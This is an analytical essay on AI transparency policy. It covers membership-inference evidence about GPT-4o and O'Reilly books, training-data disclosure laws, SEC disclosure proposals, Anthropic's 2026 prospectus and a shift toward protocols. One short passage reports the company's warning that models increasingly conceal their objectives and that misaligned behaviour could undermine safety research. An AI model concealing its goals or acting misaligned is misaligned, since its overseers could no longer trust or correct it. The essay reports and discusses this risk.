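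That 0.80 is close to GPT-4o's 0.82, but the two numbers are not directly comparable. In DE-COP the paraphrases have the same subject and date as the original, so a model can't pick the right answer from a passage's age alone. Age could still affect the score less directly. GPT-4o might identify the original more easily in a book about C# 8.0, a version of a programming language, because its training data included a lot of other writing about C# 8.0 that showed how people usually phrase things. There would be less of that writing for a subject that was new in 2024.

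Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) made the most general version of the argument in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*. To show that a model's behaviour is evidence of training on a text, an accuser has to know the false positive rate, which is how often the same model would behave that way if it had not trained on the text. Measuring this rate would mean retraining the model without the book, which no outsider can do with a commercial system. Books published too late for the developer to have used them are a poor substitute because they also differ from earlier books in other ways.

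Leaving a book out of the training set wouldn't fully remove its influence on a model. Zhang and colleagues use the example of Harry Potter: a model that wasn't trained on the novels would still recognize their text from reviews, fan sites and encyclopaedia articles. O'Reilly Media's books are less famous, but programmers quote them and copy their examples. Rosenblat and colleagues accept part of this point and suggest that some excerpts might have reached OpenAI when users pasted them into ChatGPT.

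The researchers cited all three papers. Besides the comparison with Mini, their main reply was that AUROC compares books within one model, so GPT-4o's general skill at spotting human prose cancels out. That is true if the skill works equally well on old and new books, which is the point in dispute. They could also point to their averaging by book, since Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that these methods can work on language models when the tester pools many pieces of text. Hayes and Shumailov (2025) found in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* that strong methods can succeed, though with an AUROC below 0.7 in practical settings.

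Pooling strengthens a signal from the books' age as much as it strengthens a weak signal from training. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that even small differences between two sets of documents caused significant numbers of false positives, and warns that an author could exploit this by choosing an unsuitable comparison set to accuse a developer. Nothing suggests that O'Reilly's team did so, but a study run by a publisher would be more convincing if somebody else had picked the comparison books.

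*Copyright Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors and extreme variations in passage length had skewed the results from DE-COP's original dataset. The O'Reilly data avoid the length problem, since passages averaged between 110 and 114 words in every group.

The study gives fairly good evidence that GPT-4o did better on the earlier books, but this only suggests that OpenAI trained on them. The evidence that GPT-4o recognized the paywalled text better is weaker still. The paper's own word, "preliminary", describes the finding more accurately than "likely did".

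### What would count as proof

Zhang and colleagues describe sounder methods. A publisher could hide a randomly chosen string in a text before releasing it, then check whether the model assigns that string a higher probability than the strings that were not chosen. If there were 1,000 equally likely strings and the real one ranked in the model's top 10, the chance of a false accusation would be at most 1%. A publisher can also watermark its text with a subtle statistical pattern. Both methods work only for future books, so they cannot show whether OpenAI trained on titles from 2020.

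The third method for existing books is to make the model reproduce a long, distinctive passage from a short prompt. Plaintiffs in copyright cases against AI companies have typically relied on this kind of evidence. DE-COP provides much weaker evidence because the model only has to recognise the passage. However, researchers have shown that a model can sometimes complete a passage word for word without having trained on it.

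The most direct evidence is OpenAI's training data. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit brought by authors, a US district court let data owners inspect it for unauthorised content. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) caution in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that an inspector who searches only for exact strings could miss paraphrases, translations and copies with small changes.

Rosenblat and colleagues suggested that OpenAI might have obtained the books from LibGen, a large online library of pirated books that included every title they tested. They also mentioned Books3, another collection. The books' presence in LibGen shows that OpenAI could have got the paywalled text without paying, but not that it did. Reports that Meta trained on LibGen are not evidence about OpenAI. O'Reilly acknowledged that the test could not show how OpenAI might have obtained the books.

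### The case for disclosure

The researchers concluded that AI companies should disclose where their training data comes from, so that copyright holders can negotiate licences and payment. This conclusion is better supported than the finding about GPT-4o, because the difficulty of the test is itself a good argument for disclosure. The team had the publisher's full cooperation, the complete text of the books and a quarter of a million quiz answers, and still could not establish whether OpenAI had used 19 books, a question OpenAI could probably answer much more easily.

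When the study appeared, the EU's AI Act already required developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, but it was unclear how detailed the summary had to be. The European Commission published a standard template in July 2025, which developers had to start using on their websites from 2 August. The Commission can impose fines from August 2026.

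California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources, whether the data contain copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. After industry objections, legislators replaced "a description" in an earlier draft with the weaker "a high-level summary" and allowed companies to give the number of data points as a general range.

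Shen and colleagues find three gaps between laws like these and their aims. The first is a specification gap, meaning the law asks for information that cannot serve its stated purpose. OpenAI's AB 2013 statement lists publicly available data, data from third-party partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. O'Reilly could not tell from this whether OpenAI had used any of his company's books, or even which category a pirated copy would fall into. Google's statement that its datasets may include copyrighted material is more candid but hardly more useful to a publisher. Anthropic gave the most detail, but still too little to protect copyright.

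A publisher needs to be able to submit a document and learn whether the training data contain it, which Shen and colleagues call membership access. No current law requires this. It would also be hard to build, because the developer would have to decide whether a long quotation or a lightly edited copy counts as a match. Rosenblat and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect small companies to trace every source without better tools and standards, and suggested shared, pre-checked datasets as one way to reduce the work.

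The second gap is in enforcement. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, so cases would probably go through California's general unfair competition law, which carries civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The EU Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for breaches of its transparency provisions. Private plaintiffs in California would have to show that they lost money because a company failed to disclose its training data; losses from the training itself would not be enough. A company that discloses fully also gives copyright owners material for a much larger lawsuit, so a vague statement or none at all may be cheaper. xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets and violates their freedom of speech.

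Even an accurate disclosure can be hard to check. Outsiders can't confirm from a model's answers that its developer licensed a dataset, and membership inference is too unreliable to catch a false denial. Under the AI oversight O'Reilly proposed in 2023, modelled on financial reporting, an auditor would check the disclosure. AB 2013 provides no means of doing this, and the agencies likely to enforce it have none either.

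The third gap is impact, because a true and detailed disclosure may still change nothing. Customers cannot switch to a model trained only on licensed books if every good model uses the same kind of data. Shen and colleagues compare this with US food labels. After a rule required companies to declare sesame, some began listing it as an ingredient because over-reporting carried less risk. An AI company could similarly declare that its data "may include" copyrighted works of every kind.

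Rosenblat and colleagues partly anticipated this objection by asking for legal liability as well as disclosure. Some licensing already happens without such liability. Freepik, an image library, agreed to license most of its 200 million images to two large technology companies for 2 to 4 cents per image, and OpenAI has paid several news organisations. The project also wanted automated marketplaces for content and developed that idea further in later work. But a publisher's bargaining power depends largely on what the developer would owe if it took the text without a licence. If courts decide that training on copyrighted books is fair use, O'Reilly Media could learn exactly which of its books OpenAI used and still have no copyright claim to payment. It would have to rely on claims about how OpenAI obtained the books, such as a breach of the subscription service's terms.

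## Securities disclosure and the turn to protocols and markets, 2025 to 2026

Training-data laws like California's are hard to enforce, but the SEC already receives regular reports from US public companies and can take action against those that mislead investors. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (October 2025), Strauss and colleagues argued that public oversight of AI should start with the SEC. They wanted companies to report how AI had affected their operations, customers and finances, and thought these reports would be a better basis for regulation than technical thresholds for what a model can do.

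### Materiality and the cybersecurity rule

SEC reporting depends heavily on materiality. Under a 1976 US Supreme Court test, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important when deciding whether to invest. The test has no dollar threshold. The Court later said that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its size, so a 1% chance of losing $10 billion could matter more than a certain loss of $50 million. Under SEC staff guidance, a small amount can also be material for reasons other than its size.

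Companies use Form 8-K to report important events between their regular reports, generally within four business days. A bankruptcy always requires an 8-K, but a cyberattack requires one only if the company judges it material.

A 2023 rule requires companies to report material cyberattacks under a new Item 1.05 of the 8-K. It also added a section to the 10-K on how the company manages cyber risk and who oversees it. The four-day deadline for reporting an attack runs from when the company decides the attack is material, not from the attack itself. The rule followed SEC staff guidance in 2011 and a formal SEC statement in 2018.

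Strauss and colleagues chose this rule as their model because they thought it had worked. They wrote that companies now reported attacks much faster and more comparably, and seemed to be spending more on the problem. Their evidence is thin, since they cite the SEC's 2023 rule itself, which cannot show what companies did afterwards.

### Five proposals

The SEC would begin with guidance, as it did for cybersecurity. The guidance would define material AI incidents in plain English, with examples such as a systematic model failure, a major outage or the loss of a third-party model that a product depends on. It would not be binding, but the authors expected it to influence what companies filed.

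Form 8-K would then have a separate item for AI incidents. Reporting would depend on the effect on the business, so a company would not have to report switching models, but it might have to report that a model had mispriced its loans.

The third proposal was a standing AI section in the 10-K. Companies would explain where they use AI, who is accountable for it, how they test and monitor it, and how far they depend on outside models, data or a single cloud provider. They would tag the main items in machine-readable form so analysts could compare them. The paper also urged the SEC to keep bringing cases over fraud and "AI washing" (misleading claims about AI).

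None of this would affect companies that file no public reports, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both private in October 2025. The fifth proposal was therefore to reverse parts of the JOBS Act of 2012. Before the Act, a company generally had to register with the SEC once it had 500 shareholders of record, which helped push Google and Facebook to go public. The Act raised the limit to 2,000 shareholders, or 500 who are not "accredited" (broadly, wealthy or high-earning), and stopped counting employees who receive shares as pay. A special purpose vehicle, a fund that pools many people's money for one investment, counts as a single shareholder.

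Strauss and colleagues wanted regulators to count the investors behind such funds, narrow the exemption for employees, and cap fundraising under Regulation D, which lets companies raise unlimited sums from accredited investors without public reports. A company might have to register once it had raised $1 billion this way or had 250 shareholders.

The proposed guidance gives operating metrics a smaller role than the platform proposals did. A company would watch for statistically significant changes in figures such as monthly active users, time spent, clicks, harmful outputs and "jailbreaks", in which users get around a model's safeguards. If a change was unusual, its lawyers would consider whether it had to file an 8-K. The platform proposals would have had a company publish its user numbers every year, but under the guidance the public might see nothing unless the company decided that a change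 was material.

Suppose a developer changes its chatbot and people start spending 30% longer talking to it. The increase is large enough to start a review, but investors may well see it as good news. The company could announce the increase without mentioning that some users had become dependent on the product.

### What the 8-K filings show

To show that investors lacked useful information, the researchers collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings that 1,741 companies made between November 2022 and September 2025. They used GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, to classify the tone of the 7,440 filings from which they could extract enough text.

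| Tone | Filings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 4,952 | 66.6% |
| Negative | 1,367 | 18.4% |
| Neutral | 1,121 | 15.1% |

The filings were mostly about commercial matters such as partnerships, computing contracts and financial results, and rarely about safety. The researchers concluded that companies tend to use the 8-K for news that helps their business prospects.

That description is fair, but it does not show that companies withheld risks. Companies often file an 8-K to announce a deal or quarterly results, which they naturally describe favourably. The paper does not compare these filings with 8-Ks on other subjects, so AI filings may be no more positive than others. The paper also reports no manual check of the model's labels. The abstract's claim that positive filings avoid negative news also fits poorly with the 1,367 filings that the model classified as negative.

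Researchers could run a better test by listing known AI failures at public companies, estimating which ones a reasonable investor would have cared about, and counting how many led to an 8-K. Without such a list, a low number of reported incidents could mean either that companies hid incidents or that few were material.

The paper's other evidence is mixed. It describes securities class actions over AI statements as rising almost exponentially, but the counts are 7 in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in part of 2025. The evidence on annual reports is stronger. In 2024, 56% of Fortune 500 companies named AI as a risk factor. Yet an academic study found that companies discussed it mostly in boilerplate, and SEC staff repeatedly wrote to companies asking for more detail. This supports clearer guidance and a standing 10-K section more than a new 8-K item. The largest technology companies also file few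 AI-related 8-Ks (Amazon filed 14 in almost three years), so the researchers themselves thought an annual requirement would do more to make these companies transparent.

### Harm that costs the company little

The materiality standard protects investors, and an AI product can do serious harm without affecting them much. The paper's examples include a lawsuit against Character.AI, a chatbot company, and Google over a teenager's suicide. Damages for such a death would be tiny beside Google's income. Authors have a similar problem. If OpenAI did train on O'Reilly Media's books, investors would care mainly if a court made OpenAI pay for it or customers left.

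This problem is worse at larger companies, much as it is with the 10% test for segments. A $50 million loss from a faulty model could be material for a small lender but immaterial for Microsoft, even if the same number of customers were harmed in both cases.

Strauss and colleagues accepted that no disclosure regime would fix every AI risk, but argued that the SEC's system already exists, that courts and boards understand it, and that a material fact, once public, is available to journalists, insurers and legislators as well as shareholders. They also wanted companies to treat more events as material. This is a good argument for using securities law as one source of information, but it does not help when the harm falls entirely on people outside the company, because even with a lower threshold, an event is material only if it is important to an investor.

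State laws on AI developers focus instead on danger to the public. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the largest of them to publish safety frameworks. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), they will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

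These duties also apply to private companies, and a developer cannot avoid them by deciding that investors would not care. But California's definition of a critical incident focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a developer whose chatbot gives thousands of people slightly bad financial advice might not have to report it under either the state law or Form 8-K.

### The SEC and less frequent reporting

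In 2025 President Trump proposed that public companies report twice a year instead of quarterly. SEC chair Paul Atkins argued in the Financial Times that the market should decide how often companies report, and that materiality should determine what they disclose. Strauss and colleagues used the proposal to argue that if quarterly reports ended, 8-K and annual reporting should be strengthened in return. They thought Trump's proposal might have come from the Long-Term Stock Exchange, and acknowledged in a footnote that O'Reilly is an investor in it.

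The SEC has shown more interest in cutting disclosure requirements, through Atkins's review of Regulation S-K, than in adding an AI section to the regulation. The agency had brought cases over AI washing and set up an AI task force, but the task force worked mainly on the SEC's own use of AI. In November 2026 the project was still asking the SEC for AI-specific disclosures, this time because of Anthropic.

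### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft Form S-1, the registration statement a company files before first selling shares to the public. It published the S-1 on 26 October and listed its shares on 19 November, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Anthropic must now file 10-Ks and 8-Ks like other US public companies.

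The prospectus, the part of the S-1 written for investors, contains many operating metrics. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, took customer counts and computing commitments from the amended version of 2 November. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, covered customer concentration and misuse, and the investment research site Sacra covered smaller customers.

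| Measure | Figure in the prospectus |
|---|---|
| Customers worth at least $100,000 a year | More than 11,900 |
| Customers worth more than $1 million a year | More than 1,900 |
| Customers worth more than $10 million a year | About 250 |
| Smaller customers | About 40 million |
| Net revenue retention | About 900% |
| Revenue from the five largest customers | About 25% |
| Revenue from customers breaking Anthropic's rules | 5% to 7% |
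| Purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing | About $895.4 billion |

Net revenue retention usually compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same group paid a year earlier, so 900% would mean nine times as much. Anthropic had $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so rule-breaking customers paid it roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Fried reports that some experts attribute much of this revenue to distillation, which means querying a model a huge number of times to train another one.

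In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) identified gaps in Anthropic's disclosures about its dealings with cloud providers. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell it computing power. As of 3 November, Anthropic had not disclosed how much it paid each company or earned through each marketplace, and it had not filed its contracts for buying their computing power. Strauss and O'Reilly thought existing SEC rules could largely close this gap, because the rules require companies to disclose contracts on which their business substantially depends.

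Their other complaint called for new rules. AI companies charge for most usage by the token, a small piece of text or other data that a model processes. Anthropic did not report how many tokens it processed for customers, its revenue and costs per token, or how much of the computing capacity it had ordered was in use. Strauss and O'Reilly compared this with the rules for oil and gas producers, which must report their output, average sale price and average production cost.

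Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 show why this might matter. Revenue rose 47% from the previous quarter, computing costs rose 77%, and an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to expensive short-term computing and a charge for matching employees' donations. Revenue can rise 47% because customers use 47% more tokens at the same price, or because they use 110% more at prices 30% lower. An investor cannot tell these cases apart from total revenue, but would draw very different conclusions about competition from each.

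A token is a worse unit than a barrel of oil, however, because developers divide text into tokens differently and a token from a large model usually costs more to produce than one from a small model. Strauss and O'Reilly asked for a common definition, but even with one, an average across all models could change simply because customers had moved to a cheaper model.

Anthropic was more forthcoming about danger than the boilerplate in the 2025 paper would suggest. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warned that its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work. Because models have become better at concealing their objectives, Anthropic might become less able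 to measure how well aligned they are. The amended filing added that AI might "imminently" speed up progress enough to meet a threshold in the company's safety policy.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, wrote that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, played down the danger and surrounded the important parts with repetitive boilerplate. A risk factor also need not include a measurement. A company can warn of misuse without publishing how often people get past its safeguards, the kind of figure that the 2025 proposal would have had it monitor internally.

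Information for investors does not necessarily reach users either. Ball (2026), in *This Week In AI Docs*, chose six risks from the prospectus and looked for them on Anthropic's public pages. One appeared in full on a page for users, four appeared in a weaker form or only on research pages, and one did not appear at all. Anthropic told investors that minors had got past its age checks, but its help page on those checks did not mention this. The sample is small, and one person chose and scored the risks. Still, the age-check example illustrates both sides of the argument about materiality, because securities law led Anthropic to disclose a fact that matters to parents, but in a document few parents would read.

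Shareholders also have limited power to act on what they learn. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company belonging to the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while an independent trust elects most of the board. Strauss and O'Reilly saw this as a reason for more disclosure. The arrangement also weakens their 2025 argument that markets discipline companies, since unhappy shareholders can sell but can't easily outvote the founders.

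The listing also complicates the case against the JOBS Act. Anthropic described its June filing as giving it "the option to go public", so no shareholder limit seems to have forced it. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed the same month. OpenAI was still private, though Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* in October that it too had filed by June and was now expected to list in 2027. Large AI companies evidently can choose to go public under the present rules, but they can also wait a long time. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June. That was about 141 times the suggested $1 billion cap, and outsiders had not yet seen its audited accounts.

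### Protocols as a form of disclosure

By then the project had changed direction. In *Missing Mechanisms for the Agentic Economy*, an April 2026 essay in O'Reilly Radar, O'Reilly wrote that he and Strauss had hoped to get operating metrics into AI regulation while governments were still interested in regulating. That interest soon faded, and they began to look for other ways to influence the industry.

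During 2025 they had turned to open protocols, the shared rules by which computer systems exchange information. O'Reilly's example is HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use to request pages. Each request normally identifies the program that sent it, so the server can respond differently to a browser than to a command-line tool. O'Reilly called this a functional disclosure, because the other system uses the information immediately and nobody has to file a report. He regarded accounting standards as a slower protocol of the same kind, linking companies with auditors, banks and tax authorities. Protocols also create places where outsiders can observe activity, much as banks watch payment networks for fraud.

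He came to think that protocols shape markets too. The early chatbot business looked like a race to own a single dominant platform, as Microsoft had with Windows. Then Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI models to outside tools and data. A business could now make its service available to many models through one protocol, which left room for more than one winner.

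An advantage of functional disclosure over a mandate is that companies adopt a useful protocol without waiting for a regulator. It works best when a false signal causes an immediate problem. If a service states the wrong price, the payment may fail or the customer may complain. It works less well when the sender gains from lying and the recipient can't tell. Many web scrapers, for example, identify themselves as ordinary browsers.

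A protocol may also omit information the public needs. O'Reilly asks why ChatGPT might show a user a Booking.com widget instead of one from Airbnb, and doubts OpenAI's assurance that commercial considerations play no part. MCP could carry both companies' offers without revealing how OpenAI chose between them. This is the problem of algorithmic attention rents again. Checking OpenAI's answer would still require data on its ranking, so protocols can complement mandatory disclosure here but can't replace it.

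### What the project builds now

The April essay moved from protocols to mechanism design, the branch of economics that works back from a desired outcome to rules that give self-interested people a reason to produce it. O'Reilly's model was YouTube's Content ID, which let music companies earn money from videos that used their songs instead of having the videos removed. He wanted similar arrangements for AI, including ways to pay for content and an equivalent of organic search that would help AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user) find the best service regardless of who paid.

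The AI Disclosures Project took these ideas to a meeting of 20 experts at the Rockefeller Foundation's centre in Bellagio, Italy, that spring. Its page for the meeting, *Missing Mechanisms for the Future Human+AI Economy*, says O'Reilly now sees disclosure less as a warning label and more as a networking protocol. Participants discussed paid web crawling, ways to credit sources and a Microsoft marketplace for publishers' content.

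By late 2026 the AI Disclosures Project was building its own tools, and its *Missing Mechanisms for the Human+AI Economy* lists the status of each. The project had launched an initiative for open specifications that would let people move an AI system's memory of them between products. It had a prototype of a system for agents to find and message each other. It was working on a marketplace that would pay authors for "skills", packages of instructions that teach agents how to do a task. It still had only a concept note for a registry that would choose information for agents by how much that information improved their work.

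O'Reilly has a commercial interest in the marketplace, just as he had in the study of OpenAI's training data. He wrote in the essay that O'Reilly Media was working out how to turn its authors' knowledge into skills it could sell. That gives him practical experience of the problem, but also a reason to favour a market in which publishers get paid.

The project left SSRC in 2026, the year Strauss gives for the end of his post there, and moved to Code for Science & Society, a non-profit that hosts technology projects. Its stated aim on the new host's page is "participatory, decentralized AI markets", which doesn't mention disclosure. But the project kept its name, and its founders still asked the SEC for token figures that November, six months after the Bellagio meeting.
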